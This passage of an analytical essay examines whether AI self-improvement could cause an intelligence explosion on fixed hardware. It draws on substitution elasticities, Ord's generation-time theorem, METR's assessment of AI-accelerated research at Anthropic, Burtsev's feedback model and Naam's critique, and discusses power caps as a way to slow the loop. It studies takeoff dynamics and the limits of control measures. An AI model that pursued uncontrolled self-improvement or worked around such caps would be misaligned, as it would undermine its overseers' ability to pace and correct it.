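| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

The research institute Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software-only explosion would soon end. Tom Davidson quotes its post in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so Epoch AI used 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not find the source of the tenfold figure, but calculated that an elasticity of about 0.7 would limit the speed-up to roughly six times today's pace (five without his rounding).

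A loop that reached such a ceiling would keep improving, but its percentage growth would fall. Its research effort would stop growing, as if Jones's equation had a fixed number of researchers, while ideas became harder to find. With a β of 0.4, efficiency would eventually grow in proportion to time raised to the power 2.5. It would then rise about 300-fold each time the total elapsed time grew tenfold, so each such rise would take ten times as long as the one before.

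### Two answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research. Whitfill and Wu first worked out when growth would become explosive on fixed hardware. If the elasticity is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as before. If it is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − γ, must be greater than β. With equal weights, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, that product is only 0.3, so growth in the earlier example now slows down instead of accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, which means that ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

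They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that time, computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use computation in place of people should respond by buying much more computation per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computation went with 2.58% more computation per employee. On this evidence, computation and researchers are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of computation need not prevent an explosion.

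Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computation with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning training runs about as large as the company's biggest. Computation became cheaper, but the biggest runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computation, which suggests they had no good replacement for large experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and large experiments look like almost perfect complements.

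The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs they were studying, never changed. The first version's result also depends on how computation prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted that calculation, the elasticity fell to 0.89, just below 1. With equal weights, that would still allow a speed-up of roughly 300 times.

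The two versions differ on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, more efficient training does not help, because it increases what a large experiment and the largest model can achieve by the same factor. The company can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, they can run many more of them on the same machines. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but that such tests may miss what works only at large scale.

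### Is an AI laboratory like a factory?

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually study cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas self-improvement could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to find production methods that suit what they have most of, while fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Factory data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in a company were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times.

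The argument about past experiments is more specific to AI. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computation, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress did not slow. If large experiments and labour were perfect complements, extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments, so the lack of a slowdown counts against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because total computation rose enormously in the same decade, which let researchers run many more small and medium-sized experiments.

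One of Davidson's illustrations does not work at all on fixed hardware. He suggests that with infinitely many AI researchers, some could do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, replacing the experiment completely. But AI researchers think by using computation, and simulating an experiment this way would take far more operations than running it.

The ceilings in the table also depend on treating today's mixture of labour and computation as balanced. For a company with the same machines but only one slow researcher, the same method would imply that no number of extra researchers could make progress more than, say, five times as fast, which is plainly wrong. The real ceiling is higher than the table suggests if today's companies have too few researchers for their machines, and lower if they are already short of machines.

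Davidson guesses that the elasticity lies between 0.83 and 1. A thousandfold increase in labour would then make progress 10 to 32 times as fast, and a 100,000-fold increase 20 to 316 times. A computation limit might therefore matter little at first and a great deal later. Despite the limit, he puts the chance of a very large software explosion at 10 to 40%. In such an explosion, the effective computation for training would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Effective computation counts software gains as if they were extra machines.

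Daniel Eth and Davidson were more optimistic about the feedback loop in an earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but they assumed an elasticity of 1, which Davidson now thinks is probably a bit too high. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are judgments informed by a model, and they depend heavily on the returns ratio. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new methods and estimates for that ratio, but Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence from this line of work as imperfect and mixed.

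A company with fixed hardware can also move machines between thinking and experimenting. As AI researchers become more efficient, they need fewer machines for the same thinking, and the freed machines can run experiments. But if half the research machines already run experiments, switching nearly all the others would at most double the number of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar limit on moving machines from experiments to thinking. If AI agents can do only some research tasks, giving them more computation becomes less valuable as work piles up for the people who do the other tasks.

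### The time it takes to go round

Jones's equation is continuous, so each gain speeds up research immediately. In reality, someone has to build, train and test the improved system before it can contribute. In August 2026, Ord showed that this delay makes a singularity much harder to reach.

Ord's theorem treats self-improvement as a series of separate turns. It produces a singularity, meaning infinite capability in finite time, only if the lengths of the turns add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. If the first turn takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many turns fit into two years, and even a constant gain per turn is enough. If the turns instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length is infinite, and there is no singularity however large the gain per turn.

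A singularity is impossible if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, even one second, because only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

Growth can still be very fast. If capability starts at 2 and each turn adds the square of its current level, it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after four turns. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity halfway through the first turn, before the system could use any improvement.

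A rising growth rate is therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity. If capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would never reach infinity, though after a year it would be about 310 times its original level, compared with about three times at a steady 10% a month.

The minimum time for a turn may also begin to matter only after a great deal of growth. In the example with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, efficiency has doubled ten times after 5.8 years, a rise of about a thousandfold, and is by then doubling every three months. If a turn takes at least three months, the continuous equation starts to fail badly around then, because it counts gains that have had no time to feed back.

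Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. It becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens each turn of the loop, then returns to exponential, at a higher rate, once the turns can't get any shorter. Finally, it slows as the system approaches whatever limit there is on its ability. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would bring a decade of progress every year.

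### What sets the minimum on fixed machines

The longest step in the loop is usually training a new model, which can take three months or more. On fixed machines, a training run takes at least its total number of operations divided by the number the machines can perform per second. Software can reduce the total, as AlphaEvolve did slightly for Gemini.

Some of the work also has to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of an experiment. In training, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A run of a million steps at eight seconds each takes about 93 days. Twice as many machines could do two such runs at once, but they would not shorten either run if each step already used as many machines as it could. Faster chips would shorten a run, but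 fixed hardware excludes them. The run can then be shortened only by finding a method with fewer steps or doing less arithmetic in each step.

Developers can avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility but say nobody knows how far it can go. Tests also take time, and smaller improvements need longer tests, as in Turchin's chess example.

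Trammell applies a similar argument to the researchers. Jones's equation allows progress at any speed, given enough researchers. But no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test one round of changes before they can plan the next. AI researchers also can't try every possible model at once, because even if each weight of a ten-trillion-weight model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models.

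Only so many researchers can work usefully in parallel at any moment. Trammell argues that this number rises with better ways of dividing up and combining work, such as systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. If these methods improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual conclusions about an explosion hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Few researchers have tried to measure which of these is true. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and recording when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

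### Power, memory and the laws of physics

Physics also limits computation, but mostly at levels far above what existing machines can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's AI chips use roughly a trillionth of a joule per arithmetic operation, hundreds of millions of times as much, although one operation handles many bits. Only new chips could close much of that gap. Existing machines are even further from the Bekenstein bound on how much information a region of space can hold and Bremermann's limit on how fast matter can process it. On fixed hardware, the chips' top speed limits computation long before any of these laws do.

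Memory is a more immediate constraint. To produce the next word, a large model usually has to read most of its active weights from memory. If those weights take up 300 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes per second, the machine can read them only ten times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Storing each weight in half as many bits would double that to 20, but further reductions would eventually make the model less accurate. A finite memory can also hold only a finite number of programs, so efficiency must have a limit, though it might be very high.

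Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) combine such limits into a test for ruling out runaway growth in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They assume that capability, I, can grow no faster than Φ(I) × φ. The throughput, φ, is the lowest of the rates that power, memory and data connections allow, and Φ(I) is how much improvement a system with capability I gets from a given throughput. If throughput is limited and the integral of 1/Φ(I) from the present capability to infinity is infinite, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time.

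Any fixed set of machines has a limited throughput, so the result depends on Φ. If Φ is proportional to I, the integral is infinite and a power limit rules out a singularity. If Φ is proportional to I^1.2, as in the example with that growth exponent, the integral is finite and the theorem doesn't rule one out. The test therefore doesn't resolve the main uncertainty, which is the returns to research. Another difficulty is that the paper's preferred scale for capability measures how close a system's errors come to an assumed minimum. If that minimum is correct, the scale has a top value, and no system could reach infinity on it with or without a power limit.

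Jafari and colleagues recommend power caps as a safety measure, and a cap slows the loop even where the theorem does not apply. However, with a growth exponent of 1.2 and a λ of 0.6, halving the available computation only makes each stage take about 1.5 times as long. An operator who wanted to stop percentage growth from accelerating would have to keep cutting computation, by about 21% each time efficiency doubled.

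## How much recent AI progress came without more hardware?

AI models have improved partly because companies trained them on more machines and partly because researchers found methods that need less computation. On fixed hardware, only the methods could still improve. Several groups have estimated how fast the methods are improving, but nearly all the data come from years when the number of machines was also growing.

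### Separating better methods from more machines

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by comparing how much computation it takes to reach the same level of performance in different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019, training a network to match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition program of 2012, took 44 times less computation than training AlexNet had. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Gains from hardware and methods multiply, so if a company performs four times as many operations with methods that are three times as efficient, its effective computation rises twelvefold.

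Language models improve so quickly that no single test can track them for long, because old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore put the capability of every model and the difficulty of every test on a single scale. This let them compare two models that never took the same test, as long as a third model shared some tests with each. They used these capabilities and the models' training computation to estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. A sixfold annual rise is a doubling every 4.6 months, close to the 4.5 months that Chan, Winter and colleagues used as the starting point for their growth calculation.

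The sixfold figure counts the computation used to train each model. It leaves out the experiments that researchers ran to find the methods, which companies have run on more and more machines. Suppose that efficiency rises sixfold a year only because computation for experiments triples every year, and that after each sixfold gain, further progress takes three times as much computation. If a company stopped adding machines, efficiency would rise 3.4-fold in the first year, twofold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. The sixfold rate, though accurate for the past, would overestimate progress on fixed hardware. This calculation ignores the possibility of AI systems getting better at research or experiments needing less computation, either of which could keep the rate up.

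Some methods also work much better at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested in small models, together with others for which they used published figures, explained less than a 100-fold gain. They attributed most of the rest to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation. A laboratory still using its 2012 hardware would have missed most of that benefit.

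The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a record of progress on fixed hardware. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the training time on a standard machine fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps that made training 33 times as fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person.

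However, the rules fix only the hardware for the timed run. Contestants can use other machines to look for improvements, and can borrow ideas that large laboratories found with far more computation. The model also has only 124 million weights, so the tricks that speed it up may not help a model thousands of times larger.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's training records add

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before any later training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. A more recent model, which produced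 groundbreaking results in mathematics, had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of about 0.90, and reducing that to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about 11 months at the later one. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further drop in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computation.

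OpenAI attributes the acceleration, which could easily be mistaken for self-improvement, mostly to long-term research and investment in computation. It attributes a smaller part to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a more detailed version of this explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a large stock of unused computing capacity at once. This fits the sudden speedup in early 2026 and would make much of it a one-time catch-up.

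Part of the pattern may also come from how loss is measured. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the average token becomes longer, each prediction covers more text, so losses per token are no longer comparable. But that change came in 2024, so it cannot explain a bend in 2026.

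Even with a perfect record of losses, we could not separate the effects of software and hardware without knowing how much computation OpenAI used for each model and how much extra computation would produce a given drop in loss. The second quantity depends on the lowest loss any model could reach, which nobody knows. Suppose the part of the loss above this floor is inversely proportional to the tenth root of effective computation. Then reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes 14 times as much effective computation if the floor is 0.3, and 74 times as much if it is 0.5.

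Loss also doesn't measure progress in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and comparing loss with capability. The capability scores in the table come from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds with Ho and colleagues' method. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these scores in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

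| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than GPT-4o but scored only ten points higher. These gains show that pretraining is not the only source of progress, but reinforcement learning also requires computation, so they don't show that the other sources work without more hardware.

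Kaplan's figures on training computation are more direct evidence. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. For comparison, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations in 2025 if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 actually used less pretraining computation than the model before it.

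Existing machines can easily handle a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It would take about a month on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second. OpenAI alone had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, according to an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer. A large company that stopped buying machines could therefore keep training models of this size. It is less certain that the company could keep finding better methods at the same rate, and Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

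### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

From August to October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, about 15 interviews, and records of training computation and efficiency gains. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

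METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only some of the uncertainty, so METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had estimated 1.7, leaving out the newest unreleased models.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. That is a share of the speedup, not of the research itself. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, of which AI contributes 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes its research about 1.6 times as fast. If the same 80% holds at the ends of METR's wider range, AI makes research between 1.2 and 2.1 times as fast. Most of the help came from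 AI assisting people, and little from AI working on its own.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. That finding is consistent with training computation continuing to grow at its usual rate, and both the old pace and the new one depended on that growth. AI assistance also uses hardware. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. On fixed hardware, running those agents would leave less computation for experiments, training or serving customers.

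*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, offers a rival explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's public index also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025, so it may reflect the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but it could not easily separate the causes, because companies changed their training and began to use more computation per answer within the same few months.

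If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new speed, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause and is still improving, progress should get faster again. A single year of data is consistent with both explanations. METR had access to internal evidence about the causes, which nostalgebraist lacked. It agreed that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

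Outsiders cannot check that judgment, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

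The index also covers mainly well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR acknowledged that progress on messier work may have been slower. It also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can complete, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.

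METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data, training computation or computation for experiments in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind several times as new information arrived. The finding also concerns a company that expects to keep adding machines, so it does not show what would happen if the company stopped adding them.

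### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's figures on code suggest a much larger effect than METR's estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. A model may write 200 lines where a careful engineer would have written 50, and when code takes less effort to produce, people ask for programs they would not have bothered to write before.

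Research also involves choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. If a researcher used to spend half the day coding and now codes eight times as fast, the same work takes 56% as long, making the researcher only about 1.8 times as productive. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in a post listed in the organization's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

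Anthropic employees reported even larger gains in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain is not an equal gain for the company. Even if the answers were accurate, they would be consistent with the company as a whole moving about twice as fast as before. If labour makes up one-third of the research input and computation two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's example, multiplying labour by 12 while computation stays the same raises the total input only 2.3-fold.

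Business Today reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervised, and it was not fully autonomous in any area. This share can rise quickly even if research does not speed up, for instance if Claude takes over tasks that people were already doing well enough.

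Measuring what the code achieves is more informative than measuring how much of it there is. In one recurring test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The gain requires no new machines, but this is one well-defined task with a lot of room for improvement, and a 52-fold speedup on it does not make Anthropic's whole training process 52 times as fast.

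### An experiment on frozen hardware

Evidence from companies indicates that better methods have probably contributed at least as much to recent progress as bigger training runs, and that AI probably now helps find those methods. We can't tell from this evidence how long such progress would continue on the same machines, because no leading company has kept its hardware fixed.

An experiment could test whether an AI system can keep improving itself on fixed hardware. A company would set aside a group of machines and add nothing to it. The AI system would use these machines to look for better training methods, test them and train an improved version of itself. Each new version would then repeat the process with the same number of operations and the same amount of time, for many rounds. The limit would have to cover all the computation involved, including the computation the AI uses to do the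 research, because otherwise the system could appear to improve just by using more of it.

After each round, the experimenters would measure how much computation the latest method needs to reach a fixed level of capability. The loop is slowing down if the efficiency gains shrink each round (50%, then 40%, then 32%) and accelerating if they grow (50%, then 55%, then 61%).

The experiment also needs a control group in which the original system does the research in every round, starting each time from the latest methods. If the control group's gains shrink from 50% to 40% to 32%, while the self-improving group's go from 50% to 48% to 46%, the successors are better researchers, but not by enough to offset the problem's growing difficulty. Without the control group, the experimenters might take the shrinking gains to mean there was no feedback. Ho and Whitfill's proposal to give researchers random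 amounts of computation would show how strongly research depends on computation, but would not measure this feedback.

Three precautions would make the result easier to trust. The experimenters should repeat the whole sequence, since random variation between training runs could hide a small trend. They should judge the methods with tests the system has never seen. They should also keep out new outside research, because a discovery that another laboratory made with a million chips would bring the benefit of those chips into the experiment.

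The hardest choice is the size of the models. With small models, a round might take a day, so 30 rounds would take a month, but they would miss methods that work only at large scale. If each round includes three months of training a full-sized model, ten rounds take two and a half years. One compromise is to run the rounds on small models, then use separate machines to test the methods from the first, middle and last rounds on a large one. If the later methods are no better than the early ones at that size, the loop has mainly improved the training of small models.

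## Can the loop run out of improvements to find?

Better methods have recently driven much of the progress in AI, but they could become scarce. Each improvement the loop finds leaves fewer to find, just as each infection in the SIR model of an epidemic leaves fewer people to infect, and the loop can die out long before it has found every improvement.

The comparison fails when a discovery creates new possibilities. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, developers could improve how models reason as well as how they learn from text. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* suggests that large teams of cooperating agents, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, may be another such discovery. Both methods get better results by using more computation, so on fixed hardware they would compete with training and experiments for machine time.

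### A model in which research gets harder

The model that Burtsev published in August 2026 includes both the shrinking stock and the discoveries that enlarge it. It measures capability, x, by how cheaply a research system can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. A 1% fall in cost raises x by about 0.01. Capability then grows as follows:

dx/dt = r f(x) exp(Φ)

Here r is the pace people and machines would set without feedback, f(x) is how productive research is at capability x, and exp(Φ) is the boost from AI help with research. The boost depends on the system's capability a time τ earlier, because an improvement takes that long to improve research.

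Whether the feedback grows depends on three other quantities. The recursive gain, a, is how strongly a rise in capability would increase research productivity if nothing got lost on the way. The share of this gain that survives the development process is χ, which lies between 0 and 1. The rate at which research gets harder as capability rises is σ. The model's multiplication number is:

R = χa/σ

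Suppose a rise of 0.01 in x could make research 3% more productive, so that a is 3. If half of this gain never reaches the next model, because ideas fail their tests or wait too long for human review, χ is 0.5 and research becomes only 1.5% more productive. If the same rise makes further progress 2% harder, σ is 2 and R is 0.75, so each gain leads to a smaller one. If the developer raised χ to 0.8 by wasting fewer good ideas, R would be 1.2, even though the AI system was no cleverer.

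The delay τ limits how fast growth can be, even when R is high. However productive research becomes, the growth rate of the amplified gains stays below (ln R)/τ, so they can multiply by R at most once per delay. If R is 1.2, they grow at most 1.44-fold a year with a six-month delay, and at most about 8.9-fold with a one-month delay. The delay has the same role as the minimum generation time in Forethought's analysis of singularities.

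To represent a limited stock, Burtsev assumes that the current approach to AI can reach only some maximum capability X, and that research gets harder on the way there:

f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β, which gives σ = β/(X − x)

If β is 2 and X is 1, σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 20 when x is 0.9. It grows without limit as x approaches X, so R must eventually fall below 1 unless the gain also grows without limit. A discovery can postpone this by moving the frontier. When x is 0.8, moving X from 1 to 1.4 cuts σ from 10 to 3.3 and triples R. A loop could therefore go through several bursts of growth, each ending when the loop had found most of the improvements possible with one approach.

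Burtsev then simulates how long a system takes to pass two thresholds, which stand for artificial general intelligence (x = 0.5) and superintelligence (x = 0.8). Only the gain, a, differs between the scenarios. In each, χ starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as the system becomes more capable.

| Recursive gain, a | Highest R | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
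| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The interval between the thresholds falls from 72 years to about five months, and most of that fall happens before R gets far above 1. When a is 3, the interval is already less than 12 years, even though R starts at 0.75, peaks at 1.06, and exceeds 1 only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30. A loop that never becomes self-amplifying, or barely does, can still bring superintelligence decades sooner.

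Nobody has measured the gain, the shape of the frontier or the path of χ, so Burtsev chose them to show different kinds of behaviour, not to make forecasts. The half-year delay is only a plausible value, and the 24 years to the first threshold come from expert surveys. The position of the thresholds matters just as much. With the upper one at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the interval without feedback would be 32 years instead of 72.

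The scenarios in the table also assume that hardware keeps up with software. In a separate illustration, Burtsev supposes that the upper threshold requires 100 times as much computation as the lower one, and lets the supply of computation grow. If hardware were fixed instead, machines with twice the capacity that the lower threshold requires would stop at an x of about 0.55, even if R were still above 1.

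### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If so, 100 improvements would lead to only 10 to 20 more.

Naam relies heavily on figures that OpenAI released that month about its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. At that rate, a project of 20 such tasks in a row would succeed only about 5% of the time if nobody corrected any mistakes. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on three-hour tasks in METR's coding benchmark. In a later post, Naam reported that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts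 based on benchmarks had implied.

The strongest sign of diminishing returns is a comparison that Naam repeats in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. In Jones's equation for research, the exponent λ measures the return to extra research labour, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Since 1.6 is about 124 to the power 0.1, λ would be about 0.1. On fixed hardware, the loop sustains itself only if λ is at least as large as β. If β is between 0.5 and 1, λ is five to ten times too small. This is similar to Naam's own five-to-tenfold estimate, which Naam calls a tentative calibration.

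Tokens are a poor measure of labour, however. According to OpenAI (2026), the median researcher by agent use made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, but was spending more than $600 a day on them, at public prices, by mid-August. Growth from such a low base produces a huge multiple. Fortune (2026) quotes another OpenAI measure, 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. If agent workdays were worth as much as human ones and the figures cover about the same period, labour roughly quadrupled. Then λ would be about 0.33, and the loop would be only 1.5 to 3 times too weak.

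The number of experiments is an equally uncertain measure of output, because agents might help researchers choose better experiments instead of running more. OpenAI's machines also limit how many experiments it can run, so a small increase in experiments could mean that the company was short of computation but still had plenty of good ideas to test.

Naam also doubts that larger teams of agents would solve the problem. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents helps a team get through many separate problems faster, but does much less to help it solve harder ones. A team's ability to solve harder problems appears to grow with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly. If each tenfold increase in agents adds five points to a score, 10,000 agents score only 20 points more than one. Naam acknowledges that the evidence is thin. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve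 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. This shows that a large team can solve an extremely hard problem, but we can't tell from it how much the last 9,000 agents contributed.

Replies to Naam rely mainly on other evidence. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts his case with METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic. That finding is compatible with his case. Anthropic's AI tools improved partly because the company spent more on people and machines, so the speedup comes from that spending as well as from earlier software gains. A loop with a multiplication number well below 1 can still speed up research, as in Burtsev's scenarios. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who observe that Anthropic's spending on computation seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

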